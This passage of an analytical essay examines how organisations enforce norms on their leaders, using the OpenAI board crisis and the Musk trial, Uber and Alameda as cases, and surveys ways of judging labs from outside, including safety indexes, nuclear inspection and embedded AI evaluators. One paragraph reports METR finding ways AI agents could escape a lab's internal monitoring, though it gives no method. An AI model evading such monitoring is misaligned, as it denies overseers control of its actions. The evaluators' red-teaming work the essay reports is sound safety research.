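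Employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI, so staff could now threaten to resign without risking unemployment.

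Within days, more than 750 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

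The letter shows that almost nobody at OpenAI was willing to be seen opposing Altman's return, but it doesn't show how many employees trusted him. Once most colleagues have signed a public letter, the missing names stand out, and someone with doubts may sign to look loyal, much as Li and Van den Steen's theory of norms predicts. Business Insider reported that December that some employees had felt pressure to sign and had little interest in working for Microsoft. Many others no doubt admired Altman or objected to the board's refusal to explain itself.

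On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year.

### What the law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the report. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman after a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the board acted quickly and did not warn key stakeholders, investigate fully or let Altman respond. It concluded that the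 board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale concluded only that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman, which leaves open whether they had good reason to. Some news reports overstated this as a finding that the removal was unwarranted. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith.

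Altman rejoined the board and conceded that he could have handled a conflict with a former director "with more grace and care". Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). When Toner described her complaints on the podcast two months later, Taylor and Summers answered in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. That is a fair reason for not treating the launch as a safety matter, but it does not explain why the board learned of it from Twitter.

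An organisation that wants staff to believe a review of its leader's conduct should promise at the start to publish the findings, with names and confidential details removed. OpenAI's directors had already rehired Altman when they commissioned their review, and outsiders could not compare the directors' summary with the evidence.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Much of the evidence became public only because Elon Musk sued. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Among other things, he asked the court to remove both men from their posts.

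Murati made the most specific allegation. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she answered no when asked whether Altman had told her the truth.

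Murati's account supports the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of recklessness. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever's memo linked the dispute over Kwon's opinion to that model, but Sutskever testified that he did not know whether it had been reviewed. If Murati was describing the same episode, the review took place, though only because she checked. Altman may also have misunderstood Kwon, and one conversation can't show whether he did or was being dishonest.

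David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. But the principle is sound, because a manager who gets away with misleading colleagues about one safety review will find it easier to do so again.

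McCauley testified that the directors had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were copying Altman's dishonesty. We would expect such copying from the laboratory experiments on leaders and lying. But her testimony is hearsay, she needed to justify her vote, and no 2023 survey of OpenAI's staff is available to check it against.

Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied "I believe so", and he agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of his own AI company.

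Nearly every witness had something to gain. Murati now runs a rival company, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Sutskever also runs a rival, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, which gives the damaging parts of his testimony some extra weight. Murati's criticism is credible partly because she also criticised the board, saying its decision had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Several senior people who worked closely with Altman made similar complaints, some of them before any lawsuit, but the complaints were not independent because so many of them passed through Murati. The testimony makes it likely that Altman misled colleagues or directors on some occasions, but it does not establish how often, or whether he meant to.

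#### The verdict

WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury found that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about as far back as 2021. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* explains that he sued in 2024, after a three-year time limit had run out.

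The jurors answered only questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, nor were they asked whether Altman was honest. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The appeal may fail because whether he sued in time is a question of fact. The judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

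A court is a poor tool for holding a leader to a norm because it can act only on a legal claim, and misleading a colleague often breaks no law. But this lawsuit forced people to answer under oath questions that OpenAI's own review had left publicly unanswered for two years.

### Uber in 2017

Investors in the ride-hailing company Uber forced out its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, for good, which OpenAI's directors failed to do with their chief executive. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an essay about her year at Uber. When she reported a manager for propositioning her, the personnel department told her that he was a high performer and that this was his first offence. She later met other women who had reported the same man. Uber hired two law firms. One examined 215 complaints about harassment, discrimination, bullying and other conduct, and Uber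 dismissed more than 20 people. The other, led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, recommended that the board give some of Kalanick's powers to other people and that the company drop some of its stated values, including "toe-stepping".

The board accepted all the recommendations in June, and Kalanick, whose mother had recently died, took leave. A week later five large investors, led by the venture firm Benchmark, sent him a letter demanding that he resign permanently. The New York Times reported that they held about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to force him out. But Uber was losing billions of dollars and would need to raise more money, and a public revolt by its main backers would have made that much harder. Kalanick resigned within a day. More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees signed a petition to bring him back.

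Kalanick kept his seat on the board and the right to fill others, and Benchmark sued him over those seats in August. In the autumn the board agreed to end the extra votes attached to some shares. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit after SoftBank bought into the company.

Uber's norms did not change quickly after it replaced its leader. Dara Khosrowshahi, who took over that August, adopted a new rule: "We do the right thing. Period." In November he revealed that Uber had kept the theft of data on 57 million people secret for a year and had paid the hackers $100,000. In 2018 the head of personnel resigned after an investigation into how her department had handled complaints of racial discrimination.

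Safety norms were also slow to change. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Days earlier, a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives to warn that the cars were often in collisions. US accident investigators blamed the operator, who was not watching the road, and the unit's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had set up the unit under Kalanick, but his successor had been in charge for more than six months when the crash happened. The investigators credited Uber with real improvements afterwards. The culture changed partly because the death had forced the company to examine it.

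### Alameda Research in 2018

At Alameda Research, the people who objected to the founder left and he stayed. Sam Bankman-Fried started the cryptocurrency trading firm in late 2017, with staff largely from the effective altruism movement. By April 2018 several of its senior people had concluded that he kept poor records, took reckless risks and could not be trusted. Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder, later wrote that she and others quit partly over risk management and business ethics.

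They first tried to get Bankman-Fried to leave, but he controlled the company, which had no independent board to hear the complaint. About half of the roughly 30 staff resigned. Lenders withdrew much of the money that Alameda traded with, but enough remained for the firm to survive. Michael Lewis recounts in *Going Infinite* (2023) that one cause of the quarrel was about $4 million of missing cryptocurrency, which the remaining staff later found at an exchange in South Korea. The discovery must have looked to them like proof that the critics had panicked.

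The walkout protected those who left but probably made the company worse. Gary Wang and Nishad Singh stayed, as did Caroline Ellison, who had only just joined. All three became senior figures at Alameda or its sister company FTX and later pleaded guilty to fraud. People who had been willing to confront Bankman-Fried were no longer there to question how he used FTX customers' money. This is the kind of attrition Schneider described, but it happened within a few weeks.

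TIME reported in 2023 that some of those who left had warned prominent effective altruists about Bankman-Fried, and that several of the people they warned later worked with him or took his money. The leavers described him as a dishonest and careless manager; the theft of customers' deposits had not happened yet. People who heard the warnings could reasonably have put them down to a bitter dispute between former colleagues. But a funder or charity that asked four or five of the leavers the same questions would have heard similar answers.

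### What decided each outcome

Votes alone settled none of these disputes. OpenAI's directors lost despite having the votes, and Uber's investors won without a majority. Having no vote at all matters more, as at Alameda, because critics can then only persuade the leader or leave.

Financial backing mattered more to the outcome. Kalanick was opposed by investors whose support Uber needed, whereas Altman had the support of OpenAI's main funder, and a share sale seemed to depend on his return. Before removing a chief executive, a board in OpenAI's position could ask the buyer to agree that the sale will go ahead whoever holds the post. The buyer may refuse, and asking may reveal the plan, but a refusal would at least warn the directors that the removal could put the sale at risk.

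Evidence helped only when the people who had to live with the decision could see it. Fowler's essay gave department names, dates and replies that other employees recognised, and outside lawyers then confirmed that the problem was widespread. OpenAI's directors had 52 pages that almost nobody could read. Publishing even three checkable examples on the first day would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, but the directors never tried it. Employees might still have backed him, because he was popular, whereas Kalanick had become an embarrassment.

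Timing also worked against OpenAI's directors. They moved quickly because they thought they had only a brief chance to act and that Altman would defeat a slower inquiry. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Uber investigated for four months before acting, but Fowler had already made the complaints public, so the investigators had no secret to protect. Directors who fear a leader will sabotage an inquiry can put that person on paid leave while outside lawyers interview first-hand witnesses. Suspension may also provoke a revolt, but staff can more easily accept a six-week wait than a final decision they do not understand.

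Before any vote, directors should ask the proposed successor and the main witnesses whether they will defend the decision in front of the staff. If Murati had refused, the board would have known it needed another successor or more time. Witnesses who want to stay anonymous have good reasons, so the directors may have to build a case from documents and other people's testimony.

Three famous cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because boards that persuade a leader to change, or to retire and cite family reasons, rarely make the news.

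### Would Anthropic's trust hold?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove most of the company's directors, exists partly for crises in which a leader breaks the norms, but it has not been tested in one. The trustees have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but there is no public record of them opposing the company's leaders. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had strong formal powers, which proved weaker than they looked when the board used them.

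Zach Stein-Perlman argued on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless. His reason was that Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but had not published the details. Anyone relying on the trust should look for the current rule in the listed company's charter.

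Defenders can reply that a power may work without anyone using it, if leaders behave better because they know it exists. The trustees also have advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked. They hold no shares and do not sit on the board with the chief executive, so they can replace directors who have grown too close to management. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its safety mission, and some have publicly agreed with its critics. Staff might therefore give a well-explained decision more support than OpenAI's directors received.

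The same loyalty could also lead Anthropic's staff to side with its founders, whom they may see as the mission's best protection. The seven co-founders control most of the votes that the trust does not. If several of them supported removing a colleague, the removal would probably stand. If all seven threatened to leave together, the trustees would face much the same choice as OpenAI's directors, because Amazon and Google could offer everyone jobs and computing power. Newly listed companies also usually bar employees from selling shares for some months, so if a crisis came soon after the listing, many employees would hold very valuable shares that they could not yet sell.

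The trust would therefore probably succeed in dismissing a leader, but it is much less certain that the dismissal would last. The trustees can improve the odds now, while relations are good, by securing the right to interview any employee without managers present, securing a budget for their own lawyers, and agreeing on an interim chief executive. They could also tell staff in advance what conduct would lead them to act, so that they could explain their actions in a crisis by referring to a standard everyone already knew.

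## Judging an organisation's norms from outside

A board can publish a standard of conduct for its leaders and never apply it, so job applicants, funders, new directors and regulators need other ways to find out how an organisation behaves. The people who know often have a reason to flatter the organisation. It helps to ask how easily a careless or dishonest organisation could have produced a given piece of evidence. Few careless companies would give up three months' revenue to look careful, so such a sacrifice is stronger evidence than a page of values, which anyone can write in an afternoon.

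### Why advertised values are poor evidence

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, read the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed firms. Of these companies, 85% had a section on culture, and 70% advertised integrity or a similar value, such as honesty or accountability. The companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable or highly valued than the others, and faced class-action lawsuits about as often. Their customers were more satisfied, perhaps because the websites are written for customers.

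The three economists then used surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, covering more than 400,000 full-time staff at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated from one to five how true it was that "Management's actions match its words" and that management was honest and ethical. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the first statement had a market value, relative to their assets, that was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

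Guiso and colleagues adjusted this estimate for how staff rated the physical safety of their workplace, which should have little to do with honesty, to allow for the effect of employees' mood. When they adjusted instead for whether staff felt they could be themselves at work, the figure rose to 0.47, so the size of the link is uncertain. Success may also make staff think better of their managers, and the companies had all applied for a list of the best employers.

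An earlier version of the study, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), tested whether advertised values match what staff see by comparing the values on 197 companies' websites with employees' ratings of the same values. It found almost no correlation. Managers' ratings did not match the websites either, so the mismatch was not just due to managers failing to pass the values on. A sample of this size could miss a weak link, but it would probably have shown one strong enough to tell applicants much about the workplace.

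A culture document can also mislead the people who wrote it. If a handbook says staff feel safe to speak, a leader may dismiss someone who says otherwise as oversensitive. If it tells everyone to assume good intent, a junior employee who reports a manager's repeated misconduct can seem to be the one breaking the norm. An outsider should treat each claim in the document as a prediction to test. The invented rocket company's handbook says anyone may call a halt, so an applicant can ask who last did so and what that person does now.

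### Evidence that is harder to fake

The best evidence of an organisation's norms is usually a decision that lost it money, time or reputation, and that someone recorded when it happened. An evaluator should ask for the date, what was lost and the reason given at the time, because companies often later describe an ordinary delay as caution. If a rocket company says it postponed a launch for safety, a funder can check whether the fault report came before the postponement and whether the rocket was otherwise ready. Three such decisions, including one in a bad year, are much better evidence of a norm than a single one.

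The next thing to check is what happened to people who brought bad news. A director can ask for the last five serious reports and find out where each author works now. An applicant cannot see those files but can ask to meet someone who has stopped or delayed a project. The organisation will choose someone it treated well, so it is worth finding a second person independently.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

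Admitted errors are somewhat weaker evidence, since an organisation can confess to small mistakes and hide large ones. Whether it spoke before anyone else raised the error matters most. A company that corrects a claim nobody had questioned accepts embarrassment it could have avoided, whereas one that confesses after a journalist calls has little choice. An organisation that reports more errors may simply be more open about them, as Edmondson found with hospital units, so a company with a long history and no admitted errors deserves more suspicion than one with several.

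### Safety-climate surveys

A survey reaches many more people than an outsider can interview, though usually only directors, regulators and large funders can get the results. Geczik, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Size matters* how one survey of US fire departments works. Firefighters rate seven statements about management's commitment to safety and seven about their supervisor's support for it, from one ("strongly disagree") to five ("strongly agree"). The researchers average the ratings in each set and multiply by 20, so a mean of 3.7 becomes a score of 74.

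The lowest possible score on this scale is 20, not zero, and someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to every statement scores 60, so a score of 74 is less impressive than it looks. Scores are also comparable only between similar organisations. Scores for management's commitment averaged 67 at departments with paid staff and 82 at volunteer ones, so 75 would be a good score for a department with paid staff but a poor one for a volunteer department.

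A company-wide average can hide a low score in the team that matters most. If 80 employees of the rocket company give a mean score of 84 and the 20 in the test department give a mean of 44, the company as a whole scores 76. A director should ask for results by team, as long as the teams are large enough to keep answers anonymous. The director should also ask for the response rate, because frightened or cynical staff may not reply.

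#### How well the scores predict injuries

Among 125 fire departments, each extra point in the score for management's commitment was associated with 3% lower odds that a firefighter had been injured in the past year. About 17% of firefighters reported an injury. If the relationship holds across a wider range, a score ten points higher would correspond to an injury rate of about 13%. But the injuries may have lowered the scores, as they may have in the later survey of 275 departments.

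Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a moderate link. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) estimated a correlation of −0.39 between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only −0.14 for one person's own perception of the climate. The group-level correlation means that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups, which is useful but leaves most of it unexplained.

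Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that measured injuries before safety climate from studies that measured climate first. Injuries predicted later climate scores better than climate scores predicted later injuries. Of the things these surveys measure, perceived management commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. A good score should therefore reassure an outsider somewhat about ordinary accidents. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, which are too few for these studies to test, and about honesty, which most of the surveys do not ask about.

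### Departures

Resignations are public more often than survey results, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose a safety team of 40 normally loses 15% of its members a year, or six people. Chance alone would produce nine or more departures about one year in seven. The reasons for leaving matter more than the number of departures, so four people who resign and separately describe the same overruled test result deserve more attention than ten who leave for better pay.

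Public resignations also attract more attention than their number warrants. Scripps News reported that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in the same week of February 2026, but these departures were poor evidence about which company had the better norms. Low turnover can mislead too, because staff may be waiting to sell their shares. An outsider should ask former employees whether they are free to criticise the organisation before drawing conclusions from their silence.

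### How the nuclear industry assesses safety culture

Inspection by outsiders is hard to rank against other evidence because its value depends on what the inspectors are allowed to see and publish. The nuclear industry has the most experience of inspecting culture as well as equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) popularised the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and it recommends five methods for assessing it: reading documents, surveying staff, interviewing them, running group discussions and watching people work. Assessors describe the culture they find before comparing it with what a healthy one should look like, so that they are less likely to see only what they expected.

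Using several methods exposes contradictions. For example, managers might say that they welcome questions, and survey results might support this, but an observer might hear no questions in four planning meetings.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists nine traits of a positive safety culture, including leaders' conduct, a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. It keeps inspectors at every operating plant. When they find a fault, they also record whether it reflects a wider weakness, such as poor decision-making or slow correction of known problems. If a plant's performance falls badly enough, its owner must commission an independent assessment of its safety culture, and the NRC does its own checks. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to review each plant. It keeps their reports confidential,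 which encourages frankness but prevents the public from using them.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 2,876 people at nearly all US nuclear plants. Plants with better safety culture scores tended to perform better on several measures at the time. The evidence that the scores predicted later performance was weaker.

Even close inspection can miss a bad norm. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. The plant's managers had put off inspections and cleaning that would have revealed the leak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors on site and had considered the plant a good performer. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's methods were poor at detecting a deteriorating safety culture, and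 the NRC later paid more attention to culture in its inspections.

### Scores for AI labs

AI labs have no equivalent of the NRC. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. Outsiders have therefore mostly judged the labs by what they publish.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

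Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for promising safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and attention to risk in daily work. Anthropic got 50% for regular compulsory training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. These examples suggest that the criterion measures whether a framework mentions practices that could support a good culture, so the scores don't show whether an engineer at any of these companies would dare to stop a launch.

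Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's written commitments may understate or overstate how careful it is. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Scoring also involves judgement, but they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them.

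The promises in a lab's safety framework may become better evidence of its norms as breaking them becomes more expensive. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large lab violates its own framework. The law also gives labs a reason to promise less, so a vaguer new version of a framework may reflect legal advice as much as a change in norms.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, including how each company has treated people who spoke up. The table compares these grades with SaferAI's scores for the five companies both covered.

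| Company | Framework overall (SaferAI) | Risk governance in framework (SaferAI) | Overall grade (AI Safety Index) | Governance grade (AI Safety Index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

SaferAI and the index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about xAI. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its written whistleblower protections, while the index's reviewers failed it on governance and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The index's findings matter more to someone deciding whether to work there.

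The index also has weaknesses. It averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's dismissals that October. A company can also lose marks for not endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, or for not answering the institute's questionnaire. The index is still useful, but the written findings for each company are more useful than the letter grades.

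Some other safety rankings measure how models behave rather than companies' norms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A company could score well on it and still punish employees who report problems.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

A proper audit would let outsiders check what the labs do not publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and read records of how a lab is governed and how it divides its computing power. With such access, auditors could have established whether OpenAI's Superalignment team received the 20% share of computing power it was promised.

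The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the next goal for the leading labs, auditors get more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. Boards would see the full report, and the public might get a redacted one.

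Two AI labs announced in late 2026 that they would let outside evaluators work with inside access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

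METR's reports that October show that an outside evaluator can still criticise a lab that has given it access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several ways in which AI agents could escape the company's monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It tentatively agreed, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The public version left out some of the examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Redactions can therefore remove evidence that outsiders need, even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusion.

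Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish a bank, whereas these evaluators work at the labs' invitation. They also depend on staff being willing to talk, and OpenAI's staff may be less willing after the company dismissed a researcher who had been METR's technical contact. Most of the evaluators' work so far concerns models and monitoring. A funder or regulator who wants to know about norms should ask evaluators to report how often managers refused them access, what categories of information the lab redacted, and how it treated the employees who helped them.

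### A worked assessment

Suppose a foundation is considering a large grant to an AI lab with 300 staff. It wants to know whether staff who find a serious safety problem usually report it, and whether managers usually act on it even if that delays a release. The foundation starts with even odds that this norm exists. For each piece of evidence, it estimates the probability of seeing that evidence if the norm exists and if it doesn't. It divides the first probability by the second, then multiplies its current odds by the result to get the new odds. All the figures below are invented.

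| Evidence | Chance if the norm exists | Chance if it does not | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handbook and safety framework put safety first | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| The lab delayed a release by ten weeks after a failed test, and a rival launched first | 45% | 15% | 3 | 75% |
| An engineer who took a problem to the board has since won promotion | 40% | 20% | 2 | 86% |
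| The research team scores 55 for management's commitment to safety, and the rest of the lab 78 | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 75% |
| Three of the 12 safety researchers left within a year, and two say managers overruled their test results | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 55% |
| An outside evaluator found two gaps in monitoring, and the lab let it publish them and fixed one | 50% | 25% | 2 | 71% |

The handbook isn't evidence either way, because a careless lab would have one too. The delay is the strongest evidence in the lab's favour, but its likelihood ratio is only three because the lab may have delayed the product to fix other faults. The departures are the strongest evidence against the lab, since two people gave the same account of a specific decision.

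The 71% figure is correct only if each item is separate evidence, which it may not be. If the engineer was promoted for the same report that caused the delay, the foundation has counted one good episode twice, and ignoring the promotion lowers the probability to 55%. If one bitter dispute explains both the low survey score and the resignations, ignoring the survey raises the probability from 71% to 83%. A more sceptical foundation that started at 25% would end at 44%.

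The lab probably has the norm, with a probability between about 45% and 85%, though its research team may be an exception. An applicant to another team might reasonably accept a job on this evidence. The foundation has more at stake and should first phone the third researcher who left. If that person independently describes managers overruling test results, and the foundation gives this a ratio of 0.4, the probability falls to 49%. The foundation should then hold back the grant until the lab explains what happened. If the researcher convincingly says they left because of an unrelated quarrel, and the foundation gives this a ratio of two, the probability rises to 83%.
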